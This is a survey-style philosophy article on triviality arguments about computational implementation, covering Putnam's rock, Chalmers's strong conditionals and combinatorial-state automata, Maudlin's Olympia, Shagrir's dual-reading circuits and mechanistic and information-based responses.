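2. Whenever a condition maps to *q*, map the condition with one more input *i* in its memory to δ(*q*, *i*). This covers every possible history of inputs.
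3. If no history leads to some automaton state, map [2] to that state and repeat the second step from there. Use further dial positions until no state is missing.

The strong conditionals follow. If the system is in any condition that maps to *q* and receives *i*, its memory records *i*, and the second step mapped the resulting condition to δ(*q*, *i*). The outputs are right because we assumed that the system's outputs depend on its inputs in the right way in every case, not just on one run.

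This falls far short of showing that every rock performs every computation, since most objects don't have the right outputs. But a device needs little extra machinery. It needs only one more mark for each input, although the number of possible records doubles with every press or non-press. A short program can generate the whole map by running the automaton on whatever the strip contains, so we don't have to write the map out entry by entry.

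### The zero-outputter and the prime-tester

The result for the lamp is easier to accept than Chalmers's own example, because a strip with three Ps on it does in a sense hold a count of three. In Chalmers's example, one device outputs zero whatever it receives. Another receives a number and works out by exhaustive calculation whether it is prime, but it outputs zero at every step and zero at the end, whatever the answer. The two devices therefore have identical outputs for all inputs.

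Suppose the prime-tester tries dividing by 2, then by 3, and so on up to the square root of the number. It receives a number and then blank inputs while it works.

| Blank inputs so far | Prime-tester given 9 | Prime-tester given 11 | Output of either device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about to try 2 | about to try 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 does not divide it, about to try 3 | 2 does not divide it, about to try 3 | 0 |
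| 2 | 3 divides it, so not prime | 3 does not divide it, so prime | 0 |

Suppose we give the zero-outputter an input memory and a dial. The map sends the record "9, blank, blank" to "3 divides it, so not prime", and the record "11, blank, blank" to "prime". The strong conditionals hold for every number the prime-tester can handle, so the zero-outputter carries out the prime-tester's computation, even though it has only kept a list and has not divided anything. Chalmers calls this quite counterintuitive, but says we seem to have to accept it for automata of this kind.

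One might try to disqualify the memory because it makes no difference to what the device does. Chalmers leaves this possibility open but doubts that it would work, because some automata perform complex calculations yet always output zero. The real prime-tester's divisions make no difference to its output either, so a rule that excluded the memory for that reason would seem to exclude the divisions too.

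The consequences for functionalism are nearly as bad as Putnam said. If the actor who pretends perfectly to be in pain carries a video camera that records everything and a dial in one pocket, some map gives the actor the same functional organisation as a person who is in pain. Chalmers remarks that needing the camera and the dial is little comfort to a functionalist who wants to avoid behaviourism. The result may also extend to Block's giant lookup table, a device that lists an output for every series of inputs. Any real table would eventually run out of entries, but it would only need enough for a human lifetime.

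Chalmers gives a second argument that leads to behaviourism and doesn't involve a camera. It is a standard theorem that any two finite-state automata whose outputs depend on their inputs in the same way both implement the same simpler automaton, which behaves as they do. The counting lamp, for example, implements the ordinary lamp if we map 0 and 2 to OFF and 1 and 3 to ON. Suppose also that when a mind implements two automata that could each produce its behaviour, and one of them implements the other, its mental life comes from the simpler one. Then any two creatures that behave alike in all circumstances have the same mental life. To avoid this conclusion, a functionalist has to give up either that principle or the idea that finite-state automata are the right description of a mind.

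### Maudlin's Olympia

Other philosophers object to the strong conditionals themselves. How could something that did not happen make a difference to what a person is feeling now? Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, turned this question into an argument that three claims cannot all be true:

- For any conscious state, there is some program and some input such that any machine has that state while it runs the program on that input.
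- Nothing is conscious unless it is performing a nontrivial computation.
- If two systems go through exactly the same physical activity over a period, they have the same experiences during it.

Maudlin agrees that running a program requires the strong conditionals. He also rejects tricks such as treating "sitting on the table from 12:00 to 12:01" as a machine state. He then asks how little a machine could do and still run the program.

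Maudlin starts with Klara, a Turing machine, which is a machine that reads and changes symbols on a tape one place at a time. The tape is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. Klara runs a program that is supposed to produce, say, a toothache. Maudlin then builds a second machine, Olympia, from Klara.

1. Find out which troughs Klara visits on the run that produces the toothache, and put them side by side in that order. If she visits a trough twice, put another trough at the later place and join the two with a pipe, so that they always have the same contents.
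2. Set up an arm that moves along the row from left to right and fills or empties each trough as Klara would have done. The arm does the same thing whatever the troughs contain.
3. At each trough, place a copy of Klara in the state she would have reached by then, with a block of wood jammed between its gears. Attach the block by a chain to a float in the trough. If the water is not at the level it had on Klara's run, the float moves and pulls out the block. That copy of Klara then takes over, and the arm stops.

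Maudlin defines Olympia as being in state S if either a running copy of Klara is in S or the arm is passing over a trough that Klara would have reached in S. Under this definition, Olympia satisfies the strong conditionals for the whole program, because if any trough had been different, a copy of Klara would have started at the right point and carried out the program correctly.

On the actual run no trough is different, so the floats stay where they are, the chains hang slack, and none of the copies moves. An arm travels along a row of troughs, and nothing else happens. By the second claim, the arm alone is not conscious, since its motion does not depend on the tape and it does no real computation. By the first claim, the arm with the copies attached has a toothache. The physical activity is the same in both cases, so this difference in consciousness contradicts the third claim.

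Removing the enormous copies might alter the machine's physical activity, so Maudlin describes two much smaller changes. We can hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, touching nothing, so that the copy would jam if its block came out. Or we can run Olympia repeatedly while the chains slowly rust, until they would snap if a float pulled on them. Either change destroys the strong conditionals. If the toothache depends on computation, it then stops, even though nothing in the machine has moved differently.

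A defender might reply that a difference in what would have happened is itself a difference in physical activity. Maudlin answers with a pinball table. If we remove pins that the ball never comes near, the ball takes the same path and a physicist explains the path in the same way, even though a different push would now send the ball somewhere else. He applies the same point to brains. Suppose we record the activity of every neuron in a brain, cut a connection that played no part in that activity, and then record exactly the same activity again. On the computational theory, the person might have been conscious during the first recording but not the second.

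The argument raises a difficulty only for theories on which a present experience consists in running a program. It does not count against strong conditionals as an account of what a machine computes. A smoke alarm that has been silent all year is working only if smoke would have set it off, which is not mysterious. Maudlin tries to extend the difficulty to intelligence, on the grounds that inserting the metal strips would change Olympia's way of solving a problem from intelligent to stupid. This seems less strange than the vanishing toothache, because we already judge whether a pupil understands long division by what the pupil would write for other sums.

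*The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) describes Olympia as a machine that replays a recording, and notes that the argument depends on the assumption that Olympia is too simple to be conscious. Someone who thought a replay could be conscious would avoid the contradiction by rejecting that assumption, but would then have little reason to call the theory computational.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) changes the requirement instead. It counts an unrealised possibility only if the component that would carry it is also active in the actual run. In its toy model, the system reads and writes a register at every step, so what would have happened if the register had held a different value counts. Olympia's jammed copies are idle, so neither they nor a strip of metal between their gears counts. This removes the oddity, but it seems to have a serious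 drawback. Ordinary programs contain many routines that a given run never calls, and it is hard to see how parts that exist only for those routines could count towards what the machine is computing.

### Bishop's two robots

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, connects this worry with Putnam's rock. He claims only that a rock matches the trace for known inputs, as in his example of the wheel and brake. But he adds that nothing beyond the trace could matter to experience.

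Bishop's argument compares two robots looking at a red square. The first, R1, runs a program that supposedly gives it the experience of red. The second, R2, gets the same series of states from an object like Putnam's rock, through a map. Bishop gradually turns R1 into R2 by deleting the branches of R1's program that it does not take while it looks at the red square. After enough deletions, only a single line of states is left.

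If R1 sees red and R2 sees nothing, the experience has to fade or stop somewhere in the series between them. But each robot differs from the previous one only in lacking some states that neither robot enters. Bishop finds it implausible that deleting these states could make the experience fade. He concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience, and therefore that if a program can produce experience, any open system can. He takes this as a reason to reject functionalism rather than to accept that rocks are conscious.

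The argument is modelled on one of Chalmers's own, but Chalmers objected that the parallel fails. R2, unlike R1, is not sensitive to its input, since "it merely acts like a clockwork toy". Bishop replies that losing sensitivity cannot matter in itself. If a fault left the memory that holds R1's camera image stuck on a red square, R1 would report red whatever was in front of it. But its program would be unchanged and would read exactly the same numbers as before, so its experience should be unchanged too, much like that of a person hallucinating red.

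This reply is weaker than the deletion argument. Chalmers's answer about the paralysed person also applies to the broken camera, because R1's program would still respond differently if something put a different image in its memory, and R2 would not. The deletions remove that capacity too. Chalmers has much less of an answer to them, or to Maudlin's strips of metal. He says that the strong conditionals are part of what computational organisation is, and that Maudlin's argument needs a thorough treatment of its own. His remark that a wind-up toy is not a cognitive system is persuasive about thinking, which involves being able to respond to different things, but less so about experiences such as feeling a toothache or seeing a patch of red. Anyone who holds that experience depends only on what is physically happening at the time will side with Maudlin and Bishop, whether or not they think rocks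 implement computations.

### How many automata the demand leaves

Counting gives a better idea of how much the strong conditionals exclude. Take a device with *n* states and *m* possible inputs, and ignore its outputs. Each of the *nm* combinations of state and input could lead to any of the *n* states, so there are *n*ⁿᵐ different rules that a device of this size might follow if we could rewire it as we liked. But the device's physical make-up already settles where each state leads on each input. Once we decide which physical state stands for which automaton state, the strong conditionals leave exactly one rule. There are *n*! ways to decide (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), so the share of *n*-state automata that the device carries out is at most

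> *n*! / *n*ⁿᵐ.

The counting lamp has four states and two inputs. There are 65,536 rules of that size and 24 ways to relabel the lamp's states, but many of the relabellings give the same rule, so the lamp carries out only six rules. A system with ten states and two inputs carries out at most about one in 28 trillion of the rules of its size, and that share shrinks towards zero as the number of states grows.

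The claim that a device implements a particular automaton of its own size is therefore very informative, and a theory that attributes such an automaton to the brain could easily be false. This answers the charge that computational descriptions are empty, unless we expect an account of implementation to leave each object with only one computation or a handful. Someone who does expect that will point out that even a vanishingly small share of the possible automata can be a very large number of them.

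The bound also rules out much less when the device has far more states than the automaton. A strip with room for twenty presses or non-presses can hold about two million records. With a four-position dial, it carries out all 65,536 four-state rules until the strip is full, though it carries out hardly any of the rules with as many states as it has itself. Even making the automaton the size of a brain helps little. A hundred billion on-off switches, roughly one for each neuron, have two to the power of a hundred billion possible states, and so does 12.5 gigabytes of video. Chalmers attributes the problem to the automata, whose states have no parts, and replaces them with combinatorial-state automata, in which each state is a list of components.

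## Requiring separate physical parts for separate parts of the computation

Chalmers compares the components of a combinatorial-state automaton to the squares of a Turing machine's tape. We can write a state of an automaton with *n* components as [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], where each component can take finitely many values. Each component has its own rule, which gives its next value from the input and the present values of all the components. Often the rule depends on only a few of the others.

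We can describe the counting lamp in this way by writing its states 0, 1, 2 and 3 in binary, as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The state is [*h*, *l*], where *h* is the left digit and *l* the right one. If nobody presses the button, neither digit changes. A press always changes *l*, and changes *h* only if *l* was 1. For example, a press leads from [0, 1] to [1, 0], which is the step from 1 to 2. We can ignore the light here.

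Chalmers's definition requires a system that implements such an automaton to have a distinct physical region for each component. The states of each region must map to the values of its component, and every rule must hold as a strong conditional. Two switches would be enough for the lamp if each press flipped the second switch, and also flipped the first whenever the second had been on. A description of a brain might need billions of components, and Chalmers argues that very few physical systems would have the right dependencies among so many parts.

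The new automata also give Chalmers another way to handle the case of a paralysed person who can still think. Even without inputs, a brain has many dependencies of the form "if this neuron were in a different state, then …", and an automaton with components can represent them. But Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that finite automata of this kind still have trivial implementations when they lack inputs, much like those Chalmers wanted to avoid.

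### One strip read twice

The definition depends heavily on the separate regions. For example, the lamp prints a P or an N at each step, and the map sends every strip to a number from 0 to 3. Let *h* be 1 if that number is 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. Let *l* be 1 if it is 1 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The strip PNP maps to 2, so *h* is 1 and *l* is 0. After another press the strip reads PNPP, which maps to 3, so both digits are 1. All the rules for *h* and *l* hold, but we read both digits off the same strip, and no part of it holds either one.

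Chalmers shows that this always works if the components need not have their own regions:

1. Take any combinatorial-state automaton, and turn it into an ordinary finite-state automaton by treating each whole list as a single state.
2. Suppose that a system carries out the ordinary automaton under some map *f*.
3. For each component *i* and value *j*, collect all the physical states that *f* sends to a list with *j* in the *i*th place. Let "component *i* has value *j*" mean that the system is in one of these states.

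The system then also implements the combinatorial-state automaton, and an input memory with a dial is again enough to implement any automaton with the right outputs.

Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, makes the same point with prime numbers. We can replace each list with the single number 2 to the power S¹, times 3 to the power S², times 5 to the power S³, and so on. The lamp's states [0, 0], [0, 1], [1, 0] and [1, 1] become 1, 3, 2 and 6. The transitions are the same, so this looks like the same machine in a different notation. Sprevak concludes that Chalmers's reply to Putnam depends mainly on the demand for independent physical components.

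### Records that copy one another

Suppose the lamp has two strips, one for each digit, and both record every press. We map the first strip to *h* and the second to *l* as before. In normal use the strips always agree, so the digits are always correct. But the strong conditionals cover every combination of the two strips' states, including combinations that arise only if somebody tampers with the lamp.

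| First strip | Second strip | State [*h*, *l*] | Strips after a press | State after a press | State the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | [0, 1] | PP, PP | [1, 0] | [1, 0] |
| P | blank | [0, 0] | PP, P | [1, 1] | [0, 1] |

In the second row, *h* should have stayed at 0 because *l* was 0. The first strip changes anyway because it has no record of what was on the second.

Chalmers gets round this by making every component record all the others. If an automaton has three components, and the three regions contain the strings of symbols *a*, *b* and *c*, then input *I* changes the state [*a*, *b*, *c*] to [*abcI*, *abcI*, *abcI*]. Each new string contains the whole previous state and the input, so we can work out which values the components had and what the rules give next, and map the string in each region to its component's new value. Tampering no longer breaks the mapping,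 because a mixed state such as [*a*, *b*′, *c*′] leads to strings that contain *a*, *b*′ and *c*′.

But each string becomes about three times as long at every step. After 100 steps, it is 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) times its original length. If every symbol took up one atom, the strings would need more atoms than the observable universe contains, roughly 10⁸⁰, in under 170 steps. With *n* components, the length grows by a factor of *n* at each step, so an automaton with one component for each neuron in a brain would exceed that number in seven steps.

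Chalmers argues that any trick of this sort has the same problem. If each of *n* components has *k* possible values, there are *kⁿ* combinations, and at the next step each component needs a different condition for each combination. One step later, each component needs *k* to the power *n*² conditions. He concludes that such a system is probably physically impossible, and that a real system can implement a complex combinatorial-state automaton only by having the right causal structure.

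The growth is slower if each component records only the components its rule mentions. In the lamp, *l* depends only on itself and the button, so the second strip can keep recording only button presses while the first strip copies both strips. After 100 steps the second strip has 100 symbols and the first has about 5,000, which would fit on a roll of paper, so somebody could build this lamp. But it has a little of the right causal structure, since one strip copies the other exactly where one digit depends on the other. The method would also be useless for a brain, where a neuron typically receives signals from thousands of others.

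Chalmers still regards the exploding system as a flaw in the definition, because it meets every condition and yet doesn't seem to be doing the computation. One could accept that something so large contains every computation, just as Borges's "Library of Babel" contains every possible book. The system would also have a mind if the right computation produces a mind as a matter of logic. But if computation produces minds only given our laws of nature, the system need not have one, because those laws exclude it.

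He suggests two repairs. One is to require a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition of the automaton, whereas the exploding system has many unrelated ones. The other is to require that the states be causally relevant to what the system does. He does not work out either repair, and the prime-tester that always outputs zero is a problem for the second.

### A bucket that sells Coke

A different triviality argument needs only a bucket of water. It comes from a 2009 paper that, according to Godfrey-Smith's *Online Papers*, discusses and extends the earlier arguments. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* explains the argument using Godfrey-Smith's example of a machine that sells Coke for 15 cents and takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins.

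| Money in the machine | On a 5-cent coin | On a 10-cent coin |
|---|---|---|
| None | holds 5 cents, gives nothing | holds 10 cents, gives nothing |
| 5 cents | holds 10 cents, gives nothing | holds nothing, gives a Coke |
| 10 cents | holds nothing, gives a Coke | holds nothing, gives a Coke and 5 cents |

Now we drop the coins into a bucket of water instead, in the same way each time. Each coin puts the water into a new physical state and makes ripples that disturb the air above it. The ripples depend on which coins went in before. Suppose a designer knows in advance which ripples would follow each possible series of coins, up to some limit. With a limit of three coins, the water has 15 possible states, including the starting state. The designer builds a detector that releases a Coke after some of the ripples, a Coke and change after others, and nothing after the rest, so from the outside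 the bucket behaves like a Coke machine.

Each inner state is a group of the water's physical states. For example, the inner state "10 cents" includes the water's state after one 10-cent coin and its state after two 5-cent coins. The water acts as a memory of the inputs.

The detector is new. Putnam's result for automata with outputs did not cover rocks and walls. Godfrey-Smith argues that we can make any sufficiently complex system behave like an intelligent agent by changing its transducer layer, the part that connects it to its surroundings, as the retina does in humans. The water stays the same, so if the bucket has the functional organisation of a mind once the right detector is in place, it lacked only an interface before.

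In the bucket example, the detector is probably doing the computing, since its designer had to work out the right output for every series of coins. But a functionalist who says this needs a reason to deny that the water has the right inner states, and the mapping alone does not provide one.

### Old parts and new parts

According to Schiller, Godfrey-Smith's argument against combinatorial-state automata has almost the same structure. We divide the system into regions and group each region's states by the value that the corresponding component should have after each series of inputs.

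Chalmers replies that the regions must also work in new combinations. If a state of one region maps to a value, it must lead to the right result when combined with any states of the other regions, even states that would never occur alongside it. For example, the water in the left half of the bucket after one coin would have to lead to the right result when combined with the water in the right half after three.

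Godfrey-Smith thinks this demand is too strong because real systems age. It would require a person's brain to work properly with one part in a physical state typical of childhood and the rest in states typical of old age. Surely a brain can carry out a computation even if it wouldn't work properly in that condition.

If only the combinations that arise in normal use matter, the lamp with two identical strips carries out the two-digit automaton. Neither strip has to copy the other, and each grows by only one symbol per step. So Chalmers's growth calculation protects the definition only if we accept his requirement about new combinations.

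Godfrey-Smith seems right about the brain, but it might be enough to require only that parts work in new combinations when their states come from about the same time. We can change a single bit in a computer's memory while a program is running, and the program will carry on from the altered state as its rules require. An ageing brain might well pass this weaker test, but the lamp with two identical strips would still fail it, because the lamp goes wrong when the strips differ by a single press.

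Godfrey-Smith also proposed his own restriction. According to Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Godfrey-Smith suggested that components should correspond to independent parts of the system, and that the physical states we group together should be physically similar. This excludes the bucket, but functionalists would have to give up some of the independence from physical detail that attracted them to functionalism.

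### Swapping states

How similar do the states have to be? Schiller's swapping constraint is an attempt to answer this without choosing a level of detail arbitrarily. Two physical states of a system count as the same computational state only if they meet two conditions:

- Both map to that computational state.
- If we swapped them, the overall pattern of the system's possible histories would stay the same, and nobody would have to adjust the transducer layer.

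In a real Coke machine, we could swap the state after one 10-cent coin with the state after two 5-cent coins, and the next 5-cent coin would still produce a Coke. Schiller argues that the same swap in the bucket would change the ripples and the later states of the water, so the designer would need a new detector. The constraint also fits how people repair computers, where they can replace one logic gate with another that is similar enough. It applies only within one system or between very similar ones, since a silicon computer and one made of tin cans and string cannot exchange parts, even if both run the same program.

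A reviewer objected that any two states that met the first condition would automatically meet the second. Schiller replies that the bucket's states behave alike only because we have grouped different ripples together, and that a swap would force us to redo the grouping. The objection seems stronger than Schiller suggests. Suppose we replace the water after one 10-cent coin with an exact duplicate of the water after two 5-cent coins. On the next coin, the duplicate should make the same ripples as the original would have, and the detector already responds correctly to those. The bucket would go wrong only later, once the coins went past the end of the designer's list.

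The constraint has more effect if we swap the state of one part and leave the rest alone. In the lamp with two identical strips, a blank first strip and a first strip reading P both mean that *h* is 0. But if both strips are blank and we replace only the first with one reading P, the next press gives the wrong digits. Requiring the computation to still work after such a swap is the same demand that Chalmers made about new combinations, and ageing is a problem for it too. Schiller compares an ageing brain to a jigsaw puzzle that slowly gets waterlogged. The pieces may still fit if they all swell together, but not if only some do.

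Schiller deals with this by treating a brain before and after a major change, such as reorganisation after a stroke, as two systems that may carry out the same computation. States of the earlier system then need not be interchangeable with states of the later one. This makes sense for a stroke but is harder to apply to ordinary ageing, which has no obvious point at which one system ends and another begins.

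### Two computations in one circuit

Shagrir accepts that very few physical systems implement any particular complex automaton, but argues that a specially designed system could implement several at once and still meet Chalmers's conditions. Its gates respond to three voltage ranges: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5 volts) and high (5 to 10 volts).

| Inputs | Output of the AND/OR gate | Output of the AND/AND gate |
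|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | low |
| low, middle | middle | low |
| low, high | middle | low |
| middle, middle | middle | middle |
| middle, high | middle | middle |
| high, high | high | high |

If only the high range counts as 1, both gates output 1 only when both inputs are 1, so both are AND gates. If the middle range also counts as 1, the AND/OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate, while the AND/AND gate is still an AND gate.

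We can't change the reading from one gate to the next, but we can choose which gates to put where. A chain of four gates in the order AND/AND, AND/OR, AND/AND, AND/OR performs AND four times on the first reading and AND, OR, AND, OR on the second. Every gate is in its own place, and the rules hold for all inputs. The voltages we group together are also next to each other, so Godfrey-Smith's demand for physical similarity does not exclude the circuit either.

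Shagrir thinks that engineers could build very large circuits in this way, with the same number of gates and the same amount of memory on both readings, though he has no general proof. If implementing a certain automaton is enough for having a mind, one of these circuits could have that mind while also implementing another automaton that is just as complex. It might even have two copies of the same mind in different states, with one seeing a red ball and the other a blue one. The states can differ because the same voltage stands for different digits on the two readings. When both inputs to an AND/AND gate are 3 volts, its inputs and output are all 0 on one reading and all 1 on the other.

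Chalmers had already accepted that one piece of matter might have two minds, such as a powerful computer running two AI programs at once. Those programs would normally use different parts of the computer's memory, whereas Shagrir's two computations share every gate and every voltage. One could insist that only the full three-range description of a circuit matters for having a mind. Shagrir calls this ad hoc, since it would mean that people don't have minds if some of their neurons turn out to have three stable states instead of two.

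This result is much weaker than Putnam's, because the circuit needs special gates that rocks don't have. But it shows that separate regions and strong conditionals are not enough to single out one computation as the one a brain performs.

### Sprevak's objections

Sprevak doubts that separate regions are the right test of independence, because some real computers would fail it. A machine could use different radio frequencies in the same space for different components. In a mercury delay line, an early computer memory, pulses travel through the same stretch of mercury and differ only in their timing. Chalmers raised a similar worry about virtual memory, where the computer stores an item wherever there is free space and keeps a pointer to it. He suggested that such a computer implements a more complex automaton that has fixed regions, and that this automaton is related to the original one purely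 mathematically.

Sprevak also argues that the test lets in trivial cases. By Putnam's theorem, each of several neighbouring regions of a rock carries out any automaton we like. We can then treat the borders between the regions as their inputs and outputs, and map the physical states of the borders just as freely. The whole rock then goes through the right lists of values for any combinatorial-state automaton. Sprevak says it would not be hard to make these transitions hold counterfactually too. This seems harder than he suggests if the regions must also work in new combinations, because a change to one region would then have to produce the right changes in its neighbours. The rock would need something like Chalmers's exploding records to guarantee this.

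Sprevak also argues that the account is not general enough. Chalmers holds that we can translate Turing machines, computer programs and other kinds of computation into combinatorial-state automata and apply his definition to the result. Sprevak replies that the translation may have the same inputs and outputs as the original but work differently. A Turing machine keeps its data on the tape, separate from the control states in its head, but the translation puts both into one long list. The head also has to pass every square in between to get from square 1 of the tape to square 15,000, whereas any component of a combinatorial-state automaton may depend directly on any other. Brown similarly objects that these automata can perform any computation in a single step. For example, a rule could set one component to "prime" or "not prime" directly from the digits of a number.

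We could label some components as data and others as control, and require different kinds of hardware for the two. But other designs would need other labels. ACT-R, a model of human thinking, distinguishes factual from procedural knowledge and has separate modules. MOSAIC, a model of how the brain controls movement, has no common clock and is best described by differential equations. Sprevak doubts that one format could cover all of these without turning into an open-ended list of special cases. Miłkowski (2011) also criticises Chalmers for stipulating that every computation be a combinatorial-state automaton, and thinks he pays too little attention to what systems actually implement. These objections are serious for a general theory of implementation but less serious for the reply to Putnam, because extra labels would only make trivial implementations harder to find.

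Sprevak's remaining complaint is about the map itself, which relates physical states to abstract ones. Such a relation seems to require that abstract objects exist, which many philosophers deny. If the relation depended on minds, it could not help explain them. The same questions arise about measurement, which relates physical quantities to numbers, but Sprevak does not think this makes them less pressing for computation.

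Despite these objections, Sprevak thinks Chalmers was right to require independent physical components for the different parts of a computation. But it is hard to say objectively what makes the components independent. Sprevak himself thinks this depends on what they represent.

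## Requiring physical, causal or semantic grounds for the map

Chalmers restricts how the parts of a system work together, but he lets us group the physical states of each part as we please. Putnam's disjunctive state *a*, which the rock was in every other minute, is a group of this kind. Other philosophers try to exclude such groups directly, by requiring a physical, causal or semantic reason to put the states together.

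### Labels chosen after the fact

Copeland proved that Searle's wall runs WordStar under some labelling, but he thought the labels were the problem. We produce them by recording the register values of a real computer while it runs WordStar, then attaching those values to patches of the wall. In *Do Walls Compute After All?*, Scheutz lists the faults Copeland found in this procedure: all the computing happens outside the wall, the labels cover only the period of the recording, and they don't specify what the wall would have done in other circumstances.

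Copeland accepts only what he calls honest models. He gives two necessary conditions for honesty: the labels are not chosen after the fact, and the labelled object would also have done what the program requires in cases that did not arise. The second condition is close to Chalmers's strong conditionals, but Copeland thought the first would be enough by itself to rule out the wall example.

Scheutz replied with a wall that he thinks meets both conditions. It carries out any finite-state automaton with inputs:

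1. Let the condition of the wall's surface stand for the input, and the condition of its interior for the automaton's state.
2. Divide the period into an endless series of ever shorter intervals, so that a run of any length fits into it.
3. Map the interior's condition in the opening interval to the starting state.
4. At each step, map the surface's condition to whatever input the automaton receives at that step.
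5. Map the interior's next condition to the state that the automaton's rule then gives.

Scheutz argues that nobody chooses these labels after the fact, because the procedure covers every possible series of inputs before any input arrives. He calls the counterfactual condition "vacuously satisfied", since the labels exist only for a particular series of inputs. He also doubts that we can require it, because even a PC stops following its program in a strong magnetic field.

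Suppose the wall is meant to be a counting lamp. If somebody announces a press, the surface's condition stands for a press and the interior's next condition stands for 1. If somebody announces no press, the same surface condition stands for no press and the same interior condition stands for 0. Copeland's counterfactual condition requires one labelling that works for all inputs, but this wall needs a new one for each series of inputs. The comparison with the PC doesn't help much, because the PC fails only in unusual surroundings. Still, Scheutz shows that a ban on late labels achieves very little by itself. He takes his wall to show only that we need a better theory of implementation, not that Searle is right.

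Rescorla reports in *A Theory of Computational Implementation* that Copeland, Scheutz and Godfrey-Smith have all asked for physical states that are natural and not gerrymandered. Putnam's *a* surely fails this test, but we still need to know what makes a group of states natural.

### Mechanisms with the function of computing

On the mechanistic account, which Piccinini and Miłkowski developed, whether a system computes depends on how it works. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activity produces something, as the chambers and valves of a heart move blood. A system computes if it is a mechanism with the function of handling certain states according to a rule. The rule must be medium-independent, which means it depends on differences between the states but not on whether they are voltages, water levels or anything else.

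In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) therefore argue that the names "0" and "1" in a digital circuit are arbitrary, but which voltages count as the same digit depends on how the mechanism processes them. This gives a reason to reject the regrouping that made the gate compute exclusive-or, because it separates 0.3 and 0.5 volts, which the next gate treats alike. There is no such reason to group *s*₁ with *s*₃ in the rock, because no part of the rock responds to those two conditions in one way and to *s*₂ in another.

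The requirement of a function also excludes the rock, since nobody made it to compute and it did not evolve to do so. But this requirement may exclude too much. If an exact copy of a pocket calculator came together by accident, it would still give the right answers to sums, whether or not it had a function. A function also doesn't determine which states to group together. Somebody could put a rock on a desk to do arithmetic under Putnam's map, but that wouldn't make the rock any better at arithmetic. The requirement on how a mechanism processes its digits seems to answer Putnam better than the requirement of a function does.

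### The robust mapping account

In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Anderson and Piccinini try to state the restriction on grouping in terms of information. Their central principle is physical-computational equivalence, or PCE:

> each physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to.

In a review of *The Physical Signature of Computation*, Kersten (2026) sets out the four criteria that Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini use in the book to grade computational descriptions.

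| Criterion | What it requires | Descriptions that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| S | Some physical states or forces map to the computation's inputs, states or outputs, and the physical dynamics generate the computational dynamics | weak, robust, strong |
| P | Every change of computational state corresponds to at least one lawful physical change | weak, robust, strong |
| PCE | Physical and computational states carry the same information about the computation | robust, strong |
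| U | An agent could use the system for the computation | strong |

On this account, a robust description is enough for a system to implement a computation. Kersten at one point also counts usability among the minimum requirements, but the account itself does not require it.

Chalmers's clock and dial show what PCE adds. In the arithmetic automaton, both 3 and 8 lead to 10, so state 10 doesn't determine which came before. The map assigns 10 to two physical conditions, [2, 2] when the previous number was 3 and [2, 4] when it was 8. Each physical condition therefore carries more information about the computation than the number 10 does, which violates PCE. An input memory violates it in the same way. The strips PP and PNP both map to 2 on the counting lamp, but each strip also records the whole history of presses. Kersten reports that the book uses PCE in this way against an argument modelled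 on Chalmers's, which meets criteria S and P but yields only a weak description.

PCE also seems to exclude one reading of Shagrir's three-range circuit. If only high voltages count as 1, the AND/OR gate performs AND, and an output of 0 leaves open whether one of the inputs was 1. But the gate gives a low voltage only when both inputs are low, so a low output shows that both inputs were 0, which the digit 0 alone does not show. Anderson and Piccinini conclude that most physical systems compute nothing, so they reject both limited and unlimited pancomputationalism.

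Applied strictly, however, the principle could rule out ordinary computers. In the gate whose low outputs were 0.3 and 0.5 volts, an output of 0.3 volts occurs only when both inputs were low, whereas the 0 of an AND gate is compatible with three pairs of inputs. So the engineer's reading of the gate fails PCE, as does the exclusive-or reading. Real hardware has many such traces of earlier states, like the slight warmth of a bulb that somebody has just switched off.

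In the book's account, some of a system's degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which it can vary, may be irrelevant to a given computation. Someone who claims that rocks compute could then try to declare all the awkward details irrelevant. A commentator in a 2024 symposium on the book thought this move unpromising, because leaving states out could upset the match in information. That seems right for the rock, whose map depends on those details, but it doesn't explain why we may ignore a difference of 0.2 volts in the gate. On the mechanistic account, we may ignore the difference because it doesn't affect how the next gate responds.

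Kersten wonders whether the new account makes Piccinini's mechanistic one obsolete. The gate example suggests that each account requires the other, and Anderson and Piccinini offer the new one as an ingredient for mechanistic and semantic accounts. Kersten also finds little in the book about how cognitive scientists and neuroscientists use computational models, although several rival accounts start from that practice.

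Two further objections came up in the symposium. The first was that medium independence picks out nothing special, because we can describe even the explosion of hydrogen and oxygen by its degrees of freedom and how they are organised. The second was that a mechanism might compute but be too large for any agent to use. The authors replied that such a mechanism could still meet the robust standard. They explained that usability also requires the system to do all the computing itself, leaving none to whatever encodes its inputs or reads its outputs. This requirement would exclude Godfrey-Smith's bucket, whose detector supplies the answers. Oddly, although the requirement is well suited to answering triviality arguments, it belongs to usability, the one criterion that a system need not meet to implement a computation.

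### What the states stand for

Physical states might also be grouped together because they stand for the same thing. Rescorla holds that a system implements a computational model if the model's instructions accurately describe the system, and that this description may involve more than a pattern of causes.

Rescorla gives the example of an architect who orders an elevator. Her model has four states, one for each combination of two floors and an open or closed door, and the passenger can press buttons for open, close, up and down. The engineer delivers a box that has the right buttons and a working door but never moves. Instead, a red light changes whenever the elevator should have changed floors. The box's pattern of states and transitions matches the model exactly, but the architect fires the engineer because the box doesn't travel between floors. A rock also fails to implement the model,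 however we group its states, because it has no door and cannot travel between floors.

Some instructions mention numbers, so whether a machine follows them depends on what its symbols mean. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, for example, requires a machine to divide one stored number by another and keep the remainder. Rescorla imagines two physically identical machines, one in a society that writes numbers in base 10 and one in a society that uses base 13. Each holds the numerals "115" and "20" and produces "15". This is correct in base 10 but wrong in base 13, where the numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose remainder is 5, and "15" stands for 18. So only the base-10 machine follows Euclid's method.

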